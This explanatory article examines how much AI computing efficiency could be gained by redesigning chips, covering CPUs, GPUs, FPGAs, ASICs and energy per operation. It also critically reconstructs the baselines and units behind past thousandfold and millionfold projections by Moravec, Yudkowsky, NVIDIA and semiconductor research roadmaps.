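# How much computing power could be gained by redesigning hardware for general intelligence

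## Kinds of computing hardware and where efficiency gains come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on silicon chips, and what developers can build depends on how many calculations those chips complete per second, per joule of energy and per dollar. Much of today's AI runs on graphics processors, which engineers first designed for video games. Hardware designed for general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, could leave out whatever that work does not need. Forecasters have projected thousandfold and even millionfold gains from such redesigns. Judging these projections requires some knowledge of how chips calculate and of the different ways computing can become more efficient.

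### How a chip calculates

A transistor is a tiny switch. A voltage turns it on or off, and the two states stand for 1 and 0. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, whose output follows from its inputs by a fixed rule (1 only if both inputs are 1, for instance). Gates make up an adder, and adders with more gates make up a multiplier. An arithmetic unit is a block of such circuits that takes in two numbers as patterns of 1s and 0s and outputs their sum or product. Precision is the number of these binary digits, or bits, used to represent each number. A clock, an electrical signal that rises and falls at a steady rate, keeps the circuits in step. At each tick, they pass on their results and take in new inputs.

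A chip's top speed is the number of operations it can do per clock tick times the number of ticks per second. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the figures for the A100, one of the company's AI chips. The A100 has 108 processing blocks, and its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Each block can complete 1,024 multiply-adds per tick on 16-bit numbers. A multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The chip's top speed is therefore about 312 trillion operations per second. An arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part is usually called a FLOP, and the rate is measured in FLOP/s.

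### One multiplication on four kinds of chip

One example task is multiplying a table of numbers by a list. The computer multiplies each number in a row by the matching number in the list, then adds the products to get one result per row. For the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) and the list (4, 5), the results are 2×4 + 1×5 = 13 and 0×4 + 3×5 = 15. A table with *N* rows and *P* columns takes about 2*NP* operations, so one with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, a realistic size for a small piece of a neural network, takes about 8.4 million.

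A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in a laptop, follows a list of instructions. It fetches each instruction, decodes it (works out which circuits to use), reads the numbers, calculates and stores the result. At one multiply-add per tick and 3 billion ticks per second, the example would take 1.4 milliseconds. Actual CPUs do several multiply-adds at once, so they are faster, but according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* they spend much of their time on memory access, which is slow compared with the calculation. The advantage of this design is that a CPU can run any software.

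The rows of the table don't depend on each other, so a graphics processing unit (GPU) can use its thousands of simple arithmetic units to work on different rows at the same time. Google Cloud estimates that a GPU can do about ten times as much work per second as a CPU on typical neural-network training. But a GPU is still a programmable processor that fetches instructions and reads and writes intermediate results at every step. Newer GPUs also contain circuits that multiply a small block of the table, such as four by four, with a single instruction.

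A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of logic blocks connected by switchable wiring. An engineer configures the chip as a particular circuit by loading a description of that circuit, and can later replace it with another. For the example, the engineer might connect 1,024 multipliers to a tree of adders. A new row could then enter at every tick, and the whole table would take little more than 4,096 ticks. Aman Arora, who designs such chips, stresses in Arizona State University's *The hardware revolution behind AI* (2026) that an FPGA doesn't need to fetch and decode instructions. However, the switchable wiring can keep the chip's peak speed per unit of silicon area below that of fixed circuits (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, 2025).

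An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has permanent circuits for one kind of task. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an ASIC for neural networks. Its central component is a systolic array, a square grid of multiply-add units, each wired directly to its neighbours. The chip first loads a block of the table into the grid, one number per unit. The numbers of the list then enter from one edge. Each unit multiplies the number passing through by the number it holds, adds the subtotal from the unit before it, and passes the sum on, until finished totals come out at the far side. The units don't access memory along the way. A 128-by-128 grid processes the example table in 256 blocks.

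| Chip | What the factory fixes | What can change later |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | A few flexible processors | The program, without restriction |
| GPU | Thousands of simple arithmetic units | The program, though only highly parallel work runs fast |
| FPGA | A grid of logic blocks and switchable wires | The circuit itself |
| ASIC (here a TPU) | Circuits for one kind of operation | The numbers in the tables, and the order of the operations |

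Fixing more of a chip's functions at the factory means betting on what programs will look like when the chip arrives two or three years later. Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in their online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* (2025), describe the TPU as a successful bet of this kind, but add that a change in neural networks that the TPU could not handle would have been costly.

All devices used for AI, including GPUs, now contain hardware specialised for it, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026). These devices, commonly called "AI accelerators", differ in how specialised they are. A projection that starts from a CPU therefore includes gains that current GPUs already provide.

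### Why one operation matters so much

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large store of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. The network turns its input into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple function to each result (such as replacing negative numbers with zero) and passes the new list to the next matrix. In the textbook's chapter *All About Rooflines*, Austin and colleagues describe such a model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

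This makes the work easy to count. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with 200 billion weights does about 400 billion operations per token. Some models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those count. Comparing tokens with one another adds more operations, but *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* estimates that when training a large model, this step dominates only for texts longer than about 64,000 tokens.

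Training sets the network's weights. The program runs the network on an example, measures the error and works backwards to find how each weight should change. For each table of weights, the backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size as the one in the forward pass, one to find the changes to the weights and one to carry the error back to the previous table. Each multiplication takes two operations per weight per token, so training takes six, while inference, the use of the finished network, takes two because it needs only the forward pass.

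For hardware, when the tokens become available matters more than this factor of three. The training text exists in advance, so a chip can run thousands of tokens through the same table at once. But a model writing an answer produces one token at a time, because each depends on the last.

### Throughput, latency, energy and cost

At 16 bits per number, the example table occupies 8.4 million bytes (a byte is eight bits). NVIDIA's H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second between memory and its arithmetic units, a rate called its memory bandwidth. For one list, the arithmetic takes less than a hundredth of a microsecond, but reading the table takes 2.5 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. If the chip processes 512 lists together, it reads the table once, uses every number in it 512 times, and finishes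 the whole batch in about 4.3 microseconds.

Throughput, the work finished per second, is about 400,000 lists per second in the first case and 118 million in the second. Batching also increases latency, the wait for one result, from 2.5 to 4.3 microseconds, plus any time spent waiting for the other lists to arrive. These figures are best cases, since an H100 usually reaches 80 to 85 percent of its peak speed, according to Austin and colleagues.

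Adding arithmetic units does not always reduce latency. *How to Think About TPUs*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a model with 200 billion 16-bit weights spread over 32 TPUs. Each chip has to read 12.5 billion bytes for every step of text generation, which takes at least 10 milliseconds however many arithmetic units the chip has.

Energy per operation, which has a physical minimum, is the power a chip draws divided by its speed. Bill Dally, the chief scientist of NVIDIA, lists the H100 at 700 watts and about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second. A watt is a joule per second, so each operation takes 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, so each operation takes 0.35 picojoules.

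Cost per operation includes the chip, its electricity and the building around it. Suppose these come to $3 an hour for a chip that sustains 500 trillion operations per second. The chip does 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in an hour, so a dollar buys 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>. That is enough for about 1.5 million tokens from the 200-billion-weight model, if the chip can work in large batches.

A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, keeping all the weights in fast on-chip memory cuts latency, but Xu and colleagues note that such memory costs orders of magnitude more per bit and that a large model then needs many chips in a chain.

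### Where gains come from

For decades, most people thought of progress in computing as shrinking transistors. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, and more of them fit on a chip that costs about the same to make. But the cost per transistor stopped following its old downward trend around 2012, and according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, further shrinking now brings almost no savings in cost or energy.

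The second source of efficiency gains is a better arrangement of the same transistors, which includes the parallel units, the systolic array and larger instructions. The workshop slides *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) give the overhead of one instruction (fetching it, decoding it and fetching its inputs) as about 30 picojoules on an old manufacturing process. A 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. When one instruction multiplies a whole block of numbers, the arithmetic takes 110 picojoules and the overhead is still about 30.

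Lower-precision numbers take up fewer bytes and need smaller circuits to multiply them. The circuits shrink quickly because, as in long multiplication on paper, halving the number of digits cuts the number of single-digit products to about a quarter. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding, but there is a limit.

Reducing data movement also saves energy. Representing a bit on a wire outside the chip takes several orders of magnitude more energy than representing it inside, so designers put memory close to the arithmetic units and reuse each number as often as they can. Finally, buying more chips increases total computing power but doesn't make each chip more efficient.

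Efficiency gains from software should be counted separately from hardware gains. A new program may need fewer operations for the same result, or keep the arithmetic units busier. One way to separate the two is to run the new program on the old chip, where any improvement comes from software. Lower numerical precision can involve both software and hardware. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16, while still calculating in 16, halves the weight data a chip has to read, even on an old chip, but faster 8-bit arithmetic requires 8-bit circuits.

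The gain from redesign is the improvement that remains when the generation of transistors, the amount of silicon and the quality of the program's results all stay the same. Dally's breakdown of NVIDIA's progress shows how much redesign has contributed. Overall, the peak inference speed of a single NVIDIA product rose roughly 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024, from about 4 trillion to 20,000 trillion operations per second.

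| Source of gain | Dally's factor, 2012 to 2024 | Redesign? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | About 3 | No |
| Arrangement: larger instructions | About 12.5 | Yes |
| Arrangement: skipping zeros | About 2 | Yes |
| Lower precision, from 32 bits to 4 | About 32 | Yes |
| Less data movement | No separate figure | Yes |
| More silicon per product | About 2 | No |
| More chips | Outside the count | No |
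| Better software | Separate from the count | No |

The redesign factors multiply to 800, while everything else contributes a factor of 6. The contributions were more even in earlier decades. *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2012), a white paper from researchers in the field, cites an estimate that design and transistor technology had contributed about equally since 1985, with design worth a factor of about 80.

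The figure of 800 is based on peak speeds and compares operations on 4-bit numbers with operations on 32-bit numbers, which are not equivalent. Skipping zeros helps only if the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. Energy per operation improved 1,250-fold overall, not 5,000-fold, because the newer product draws about four times the power. Some of the gain cannot be repeated, since 4-bit numbers cannot be shortened by another factor of eight. Dally expects roughly another tenfold gain from number formats, skipping zeros and data movement, and 10 to 100 times from more efficient models, which is a software improvement.

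Spending has also mattered. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about ten-million-fold over the same twelve years. Even if the full 5,000-fold gain per chip applied to those runs, the remaining factor of 2,000 would have come from using more chips and running them longer.

### Why forecasters want the number

If AI of a given ability takes a certain number of operations, the price of an operation largely determines when someone can afford it. *AI Chips* (2020), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, equates a chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU with 26 years of CPU improvement at the historical pace of shrinking transistors. A forecaster who wrongly assumes another thousandfold gain may therefore be wrong by decades about when AI becomes affordable. The gain left from redesign also affects how fast AI could improve once it helps to design its own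 hardware. Arora's group already uses machine learning to narrow down the millions of possible FPGA designs, and the chip industry expects stronger AI to improve both design and manufacturing, according to EMSNow's *Powering AI* (2026), a summary of an industry report. AI running on better chips could then do more work on the next design. If redesign can add only another factor of ten, further gains will soon depend on new transistors and new factories, which take years to build, whereas a remaining factor of a million would let this cycle go much further through design alone.

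## What the thousandfold and millionfold projections measure

To check a projected gain, a reader needs to know its baseline, unit, workload and means. The baseline is the machine, date and program used for comparison. The unit is the quantity that improves, such as throughput, latency, energy or cost. The workload is the task, and the means are the changes behind the gain, which can be new circuits, smaller transistors, better software or more chips.

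Each of these can change the projected gain by orders of magnitude. If a GPU is ten times as fast as a CPU, a chip a thousand times as fast as the CPU is only a hundred times as fast as the GPU. In the H100 example, batching alone raised throughput about 300-fold but made latency worse. Most well-known projections leave at least one of the four unstated, so the reader has to reconstruct it from the calculation.

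### Moravec's rewired PDP-10

Hans Moravec (1976) made one of the most explicit calculations in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, arguing that AI was progressing slowly because its computers were about a million times too weak. He used the PDP-10, a large computer found in AI laboratories at the time, as his typical machine.

To compare a computer with a brain, Moravec needed a unit that applies to both, and he chose the variety of states a system can reach. A step that can lead to any of *N* equally likely states counts as log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, and dividing by the time per step gives bits per second. In one microsecond, the PDP-10 carried out one of 2<sup>5</sup> instructions on one of 2<sup>4</sup> registers and one of 2<sup>18</sup> memory locations. That makes 2<sup>27</sup> possibilities, or 27 million bits per second. But the order of the instructions often makes no difference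 to the result. Moravec assumed that it never does, which lowers the figure by 18.5 million to 8.5 million bits per second.

For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that can each fire or not fire once per millisecond. This gives 40 trillion bits per second, 4.7 million times the PDP-10's figure, and he rounded this ratio to a million. He also estimated that matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s, which he cut to about 100,000 because a computer can skip parts of a picture.

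Moravec then estimated what the PDP-10's own parts could do if they were rewired for each new task. Assuming 100,000 devices that could each change state in 100 nanoseconds, he got 10<sup>5</sup> / 10<sup>-7</sup> = 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second. By this count, reorganisation alone would increase the machine's computing power by a factor of about 118,000, leaving it a factor of 40 below the brain.

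The figure of a trillion changes per second requires every device to make a useful change at every step. Real circuits don't work like that, because a gate's output follows from its inputs and most gates produce only intermediate results. Adding two 36-bit numbers, the PDP-10's standard length, takes about 180 gates, five for each binary digit. If all the devices did nothing but add, a trillion changes per second would give about 5.6 billion additions per second. The original machine ran roughly a million instructions per second, so the gain in additions is at most about 5,600-fold. The other factor of 20 comes from the choice of unit.

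The rewired machine would also run short of data. Moravec acknowledged that its memory would still hold only 9.4 million bits. By his measure, the original PDP-10 needed about a second to exhaust the variety that such a memory allows, and the rewired one would need nine microseconds. The disk could deliver only 6.4 million new bits per second.

The only drawback of rewiring that Moravec mentioned was extra programming time, but that alone can outweigh the time saved. In his own example, the PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to filter a small picture. If an engineer needed a month to design the wiring for this filter, the rewired machine would have to process about 260,000 pictures before it saved any time. Rewiring also requires more hardware, since switchable wiring takes up silicon and permanent wiring means making a new chip for each task. However, Moravec thought that cheap manufacture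 of chips in small quantities might make his figures too pessimistic.

The gain implied by Moravec's energy figures depends heavily on the baseline. A standard logic gate of 1976 could change state 100 million times a second on a milliwatt, or 10<sup>11</sup> times per joule. The PDP-10 drew 10 kilowatts and managed 850 bits per joule, about 118 million times fewer. But Moravec thought that careful engineers could already build an equivalent machine that drew ten watts. Against that baseline, the gates are only 118,000 times more efficient. The remaining factor of a thousand would come from careful engineering rather than from reorganising the processor.

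Moravec's millionfold gain was a thousandfold price cut multiplied by a thousandfold increase in spending, and did not depend on rewiring. In 1976, $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and he estimated that a million of these would match a brain. A million dollars would buy a thousand. He expected prices to fall 100-fold in the next five years, as cheap processors found a mass market, and tenfold in the five years after that. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million small computers, joined by a switching network, and bring human equivalence within reach by about 1986.

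Moravec's predictions about price and intelligence did not come true on time. A million machines, each running about a million instructions per second, would do a trillion per second. The first supercomputer to sustain a trillion arithmetic operations per second, ASCI Red, reached that speed at the end of 1996, ten years late, and cost tens of millions of dollars. Nobody had a program that could use that speed to achieve human-level ability. Moravec had also assumed that prices would fall by a factor of 1,000 in ten years, but the tenfold fall every five years in his own data would have given a factor of only 100.

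### Yudkowsky's thousand-processor chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described a route to a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own design until it surpassed human intelligence. He observed that a primitive CPU takes thousands of transistors and a modern one millions, so a modern chip could hold about a thousand primitive processors. He thought chipmakers instead used the transistors to make a single processor faster because programmers did not know how to use a chip with so many processors.

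Yudkowsky expected AI to remove this obstacle. A "self-optimizing compiler" would understand programs well enough to rewrite them for any machine. Intel could then design thousand-processor chips, and supercomputers with a billion processors would replace those with a million CPUs. He hoped this would be more than enough to run a seed AI. But new chips take years to develop, so his plan did not rely on them. In a note he added later, he described much of the document as obsolete.

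These figures are numbers of processors, not gains in speed. A primitive processor built from a fraction of a modern processor's transistors is slower than the modern one, and many programs do not divide neatly among processors. In a passage on parallel programming, Yudkowsky hoped only that a program that could not run a hundred times faster on a hundred processors might run ten times faster. If speed always grew with the square root of the number of processors, as in this example, a thousand processors would give a speedup of about 32 times.

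The hardware change has since happened for neural networks, without the compiler. NVIDIA's A100 does about 110,000 multiply-adds per clock cycle, so a forecaster starting from a current GPU can't count Yudkowsky's thousandfold gain again.

### A forum estimate of ten thousand

In an online discussion some years before 2020, one participant estimated that CPUs were about 10,000 times less efficient than they could be for the algorithms of general intelligence. They argued that a CPU uses tens or hundreds of thousands of transistors for an exact multiplication, while AI mostly needs huge numbers of rough weighted sums. Circuits built for such sums would remove part of this waste, and analogue circuits would remove another part.

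A sceptic asked how anyone could know this without knowing the algorithms. The participant replied that all the main approaches to AI consisted largely of big matrix multiplications, which has proved true of language models. The sceptic also objected that developers can't easily improve an algorithm once it is fixed in a chip, and that the more flexible the algorithm, the less there is to gain from fixing it. The participant thought a learning method could stay fixed while the weights changed. Neural networks do work this way, but researchers still often change how the networks are designed, so the objection still partly holds.

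The 10,000-fold estimate uses the CPU as its baseline but doesn't specify whether "efficient" refers to energy, silicon or money. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, so the accompanying claim that it equals a decade of exponential progress holds only if hardware performance doubles every nine months. At one doubling every two years, the same gain would take about 27 years.

Chip designers have probably achieved much of this gain already. Dally's 800-fold gain from redesign came partly from less exact arithmetic. It is measured against a GPU, so it is in addition to any gain from the move from CPUs to GPUs.

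### One multiplier for every weight

A calculation from another forum discussion shows how a correct millionfold figure can mislead. A GPU reuses the same multipliers for one part of a neural network after another. The calculation assumes instead that every weight has its own multiply-add unit, as every connection in the brain has its own synapse. Neurons work at about a thousand steps per second and an H100's clock ticks 1.755 billion times per second, so each step would be one to two million times faster than in a brain.

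The participant then calculated how much silicon a model with 175 billion weights would need. At 563,818 multiply-add units per H100, it would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s, roughly 300 square metres. This estimate is probably too low. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so an H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second corresponds to only about 282,000 units, which doubles the silicon required.

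Throughput per chip does not change. The new machine has 310,000 times as many multipliers as one H100, running at the same clock speed, so it does as many operations per second as 310,000 ordinary H100s. Keeping each weight beside its multiplier would avoid fetching it from memory, but the calculation does not include that separate gain.

Most of the multipliers would often be idle, because each layer of the network needs the results of the layer before it. In a model with 100 layers, a single text keeps only one layer busy at a time. The other layers could meanwhile work on other texts, which restores the throughput if there are enough users. Someone who needs one answer as fast as possible might pay for such a machine, but the millionfold speed would bring almost no benefit to a buyer who wants the most answers per dollar.

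### NVIDIA's "Million-X"

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has used "million" for several different quantities. Architosh (2021) reported that he presented "Million X" climate science in a keynote, with a workload of climate simulation at 10,000 to 100,000 times the resolution of existing weather models. According to BigDATAwire (2022), he said in March 2022 that NVIDIA had already sped up AI a million-fold over the past decade.

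NVIDIA's *Mega Factor* attributes the millionfold gain to three sources. Better GPUs and their software account for a factor of 1,000 over ten years, and using whole data centres instead of single chips accounts for a factor of nearly 100,000. The third source is AI methods that replace conventional simulation. The first two alone would multiply to nearly 100 million, so they can't be independent factors of the million.

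The company's own example shows the overlap. In 2015, one GPU took nearly a month to train ResNet-50, a network that recognises images. A supercomputer with thousands of newer GPUs later did it in less than half a minute. The speedup was about 86,000-fold, close to the figure for data centres, but it came partly from each newer GPU being faster. If the supercomputer used 4,000 GPUs, each was about 22 times as fast as the 2015 GPU. The factor of 4,000 comes from using more chips, and the factor of 22 comes from smaller transistors and better software as well as redesign.

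Dally's 5,000-fold gain per product also accounts for only part of Huang's millionfold figure, leaving at least a factor of 200 to come from other sources.

Huang later predicted another millionfold acceleration of AI over the next ten years. PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT* quotes a list of means, from new chips and interconnects to new algorithms and models, and adds that it isn't clear how anyone would measure the result. In 2026, Capacity quoted Huang as claiming 40 million times more compute in ten years. The figure directly followed a list of seven chips and five rack-sized computers, so it seems to compare whole systems. Huang also said that demand for computing had grown a millionfold in two years, but that figure doesn't measure efficiency.

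### The Decadal Plan

In its *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020), the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research consortium, sets a goal of improving energy efficiency more than a millionfold. It set this goal because the energy that general-purpose computing uses doubles about every three years, while the world's energy production grows by about 2 percent a year. In slides from 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association warns that by 2040 computing could need more energy than the world produces.

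The million itself comes from a curve fitted to CPUs from 1971 to 2019. The curve relates instructions to bit transitions, the switches between 0 and 1 inside the chip. A presentation from SLAC (2023), a US national laboratory, gives it as

instructions per second = 0.1 × (bit transitions per second)<sup>0.64</sup>

Because the exponent is below 1, a hundred times as many transitions yield only 19 times as many instructions. Moravec's figure for the PDP-10's parts is a trillion transitions per second, for which the formula gives 4.8 million instructions per second. The PDP-10 executed about one million, so it wasn't especially wasteful by CPU standards.

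According to the interim report, raising the exponent by only about 30 percent would make computing a million times as efficient. For a single processor, the formula gives a smaller gain. A CPU that executes 100 billion instructions per second needs 5.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> transitions per second, which would draw a realistic 56 watts at the report's 10<sup>-17</sup> joules per transition. With an exponent of 0.83 and the same factor of 0.1, it would need 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> transitions per second, a saving of about 21,000-fold. A millionfold saving requires an exponent of about 0.94. The target in the 2021 slides is about 1.

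An exponent of 1 would mean ten transitions per instruction, far fewer than an ordinary 36-bit addition needs. Hardware that met this target would have to represent numbers differently or produce approximate results. The Semiconductor Research Corporation concedes that it has no clear theory of why the exponent has its present value, and describes the plan as "the what, not the how". The millionfold figure is therefore a research goal, not an estimate of what any particular design could save.

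AI hardware also already has some of this saving. The plan's curve describes CPUs, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) pointed out that GPUs and more specialised chips already avoid much of the energy that CPUs spend managing instructions.

### The Department of Energy's thousandfold goal

The programme Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) has a smaller target and a deadline. In January 2022 the U.S. Department of Energy (2023) announced that it wanted the energy efficiency of microelectronics to double every two years. At that rate, ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, would take until 2042. The department's *EES2 Pledge*, which companies and laboratories sign, instead sets a target of a thousandfold improvement by 2040, which requires a doubling every 1.8 years from 2022. *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, a draft by Kaarsberg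 and Shankar (2024), covers the next 20 years, which would move the date to 2044.

Kaarsberg and Shankar express energy use per bit, per instruction and per application. An improvement in one of these measures may not improve the others. For example, a program that needs a tenth of the operations cuts the energy per application tenfold but doesn't change the energy per instruction. Adding gains from different layers can therefore suggest a larger improvement than any user sees.

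The means include new materials and transistors, chips stacked in three dimensions, circuits that calculate inside the memory, and software designed together with the hardware. The roadmap covers 55 technologies, and Kaarsberg and Shankar expect none of them to reach the goal alone. They offer the figures as benchmarks for developers to beat, not as a forecast. SLAC (2026) reports more than 100 signatories, which have committed to cooperate on research but not to deliver a chip.

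A thousandfold gain over twenty years would also match the earlier pace of progress. Chip efficiency doubled about every two years for decades, mainly because transistors shrank, until progress slowed around 2005. EES2 is an attempt to restore that pace by means other than shrinking transistors.

Only three of these projections are meant to isolate what redesign can add: Moravec's rewired PDP-10, Yudkowsky's thousand-processor chips and the forum estimate of 10,000. All three start from a CPU-style machine, so current AI chips already provide part of each gain.

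| Projection | Gain | Baseline | Unit | Workload | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, rewired PDP-10 | About 118,000 | PDP-10 | Bits per second, by variety of states | Any, with new wiring for each task | Reorganising the same devices |
| Moravec, forecast for 1986 | 1 million | One $1,000 computer of 1976 | Total computing power | Human-level intelligence | Falling prices and higher spending |
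| Yudkowsky | 1,000 | Single-processor chip of about 2000 | Number of processors | Self-improving AI | Simpler processors and a new compiler |
| Forum estimate | 10,000 | CPU | Not stated | General intelligence | Specialised and analogue circuits |
| One multiplier per weight | 1 to 2 million | Human brain | Latency per step | Network with 175 billion weights | At least 310,000 times the silicon of one H100 |
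| Million-X, past decade | 1 million | NVIDIA hardware of about 2012 | Speed, not defined further | AI | Better chips, software and more chips |
| Million-X, next decade | 1 million | AI systems at the time of the prediction | Not stated | AI | Chips, networks, algorithms and models |
| Decadal Plan | Over 1 million | CPU trend from 1971 to 2019 | Energy | General-purpose computing | Left open |
| EES2 | 1,000 | Chips of 2022 | Energy per bit, instruction or application | All microelectronics | Everything from materials to software |

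## Savings from circuits specialised for neural-network arithmetic

Specialised digital circuits use less energy on instructions, work with numbers that have fewer bits, and skip multiplications by zero. Each of these savings has a limit, which a forecaster can estimate from the energy that single operations use.

### The energy of one operation

In 2014 Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published estimates of the energy that common computing operations use. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reproduces them and adds the silicon area of each arithmetic circuit. The figures apply to a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations older than the one used for current AI chips. Floating-point numbers, which have a few significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, need larger circuits than integers (whole numbers).

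| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 16-bit integer addition | 0.05 | 67 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
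| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | |
| Reading 32 bits from main memory | 640 | |

A processor also uses energy to handle the instruction for each operation. Dally gives 250 picojoules for one instruction on the ARM A-15, a CPU made on a 28-nanometre process. A 16-bit addition on that process takes 0.032 picojoules, so the instruction takes about 7,800 times as much energy as the addition. Removing all instruction overhead could therefore reduce energy use by at most that factor, and only in a program that does nothing but 16-bit additions, one per instruction.

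Neural networks mostly need multiply-adds, which take more energy than additions. A 16-bit floating-point multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules at 45 nanometres and about 1 picojoule at 28, if its energy falls in proportion to that of the addition. A designer could then reduce energy use by a factor of at most about 250. For a GPU, whose simpler instructions use about 30 picojoules at 45 nanometres on top of the arithmetic, the maximum is 31.5 / 1.5 = 21.

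These ratios are rough. In a 2026 lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally put a CPU's instruction overhead at 100 times a GPU's, but the A-15 figure implies only about 13 times. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) gives 0.18 picojoules for a 16-bit addition at 45 nanometres, more than three times the figure in the table, even though Horowitz co-wrote the paper. A projection based on the energy of a single addition could be wrong by a similar factor.

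### Customising a video encoder step by step

*Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011) examined how much of the overhead a design can remove in practice. The test program compressed high-definition video into the H.264 format. It divided each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and searched an earlier frame for a similar block, so that it only had to store the difference. On the starting system of four simple general-purpose processors, this search took 92 percent of both the time and the energy.

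The processors used about 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC doing the same job, and would have needed 500 times as much silicon to match the ASIC's speed. Heavily optimised software on an Intel Pentium 4 had a similar energy gap to the ASIC, and its compression was 20 percent worse.

Each frame took about 8.6 billion instructions at 140 picojoules each, or 1.2 joules in total. Hameed and colleagues calculated that eliminating instruction fetching and decoding would improve efficiency by less than a third. Eliminating everything except the arithmetic units would cut energy use by a factor of only 20. The remaining factor of 25 had to come from the arithmetic itself, partly because the processors used many instructions to load data, shift it and calculate addresses. A circuit built for the task can avoid most of this work.

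The researchers first added parallel units like those in GPUs and in Intel's processors. One instruction could then do 8 to 18 operations, and a processor could start two or three operations per clock tick. They also merged common sequences of operations into single instructions, which saved less than a factor of two. Together, these changes made the encoder 14 times as fast and 10 times as energy-efficient, but it still used 50 times as much energy as the ASIC.

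Parallel units closed only part of the gap because the arithmetic itself used so little energy. The program mostly used integers of 8 to 16 bits, and an operation on these takes a few tenths of a picojoule. Even if an instruction for 16 operations used no more than the original 140 picojoules, each operation would carry almost 9 picojoules of overhead. Wider units would have spread the overhead over more operations, but ordinary registers could not supply them with data fast enough, and small blocks of pixels would have left parts of them idle.

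Hameed and colleagues next built what they called "magic" instructions. For the search, they designed a grid that compares 256 pairs of pixels at once. Special registers feed all 256 positions, shift the picture in any direction in one clock cycle and keep the pixels for the next comparison. The grid adds up its results as it produces them, so it doesn't have to store them. This design made the main search 200 to 300 times as efficient as on the original processors.

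The last stage of the encoder, which packs the results into a stream of bits, is sequential, and parallel units hardly helped. It used only 1.7 percent of the original energy, but left unchanged, it would have limited the total gain to 1 / 0.017, or about 59-fold, however efficient the rest became. The researchers redesigned this stage too and cut its energy eightfold. The finished encoder was about 160 times as efficient as the original and within a factor of three of the ASIC.

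Going from 10-fold to 160-fold required two or three special units for each part of the program. Neural networks are easier to specialise for, because most of their work is matrix multiplication, which one kind of unit can do. However, the 500-fold gap does not apply to them. Hameed and colleagues noted that floating-point operations take about ten times as much energy as small integer operations, so a processor with ten parallel floating-point units is already close to the efficiency limit. Programs that spend most of their energy on memory also gain little. Pedram and colleagues estimated that specialised circuits give 10-fold to 1,000-fold savings, but only where the memory is idle most of the time.

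### One instruction for a block of multiplications

NVIDIA applied the same idea to neural networks in 2017, when its V100 chip introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiply-adds, so the instruction performs 64. An earlier instruction performed only four, with the same energy overhead of about 30 picojoules.

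| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Total per multiply-add (picojoules) | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 95% |
| Short row times column | 4 | 6 | 9 | 83% |
| Four-by-four block | 64 | 110 | 2.2 | 21% |

The total per multiply-add falls by a factor of 14, close to the 12.5 that Dally attributes to complex instructions. Dally's slides give the first two overheads relative to the arithmetic, as 2,000 and 500 percent, and the third as a share of the total. Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an NVIDIA article, that Dally considers GPUs with such instructions as efficient as dedicated accelerators.

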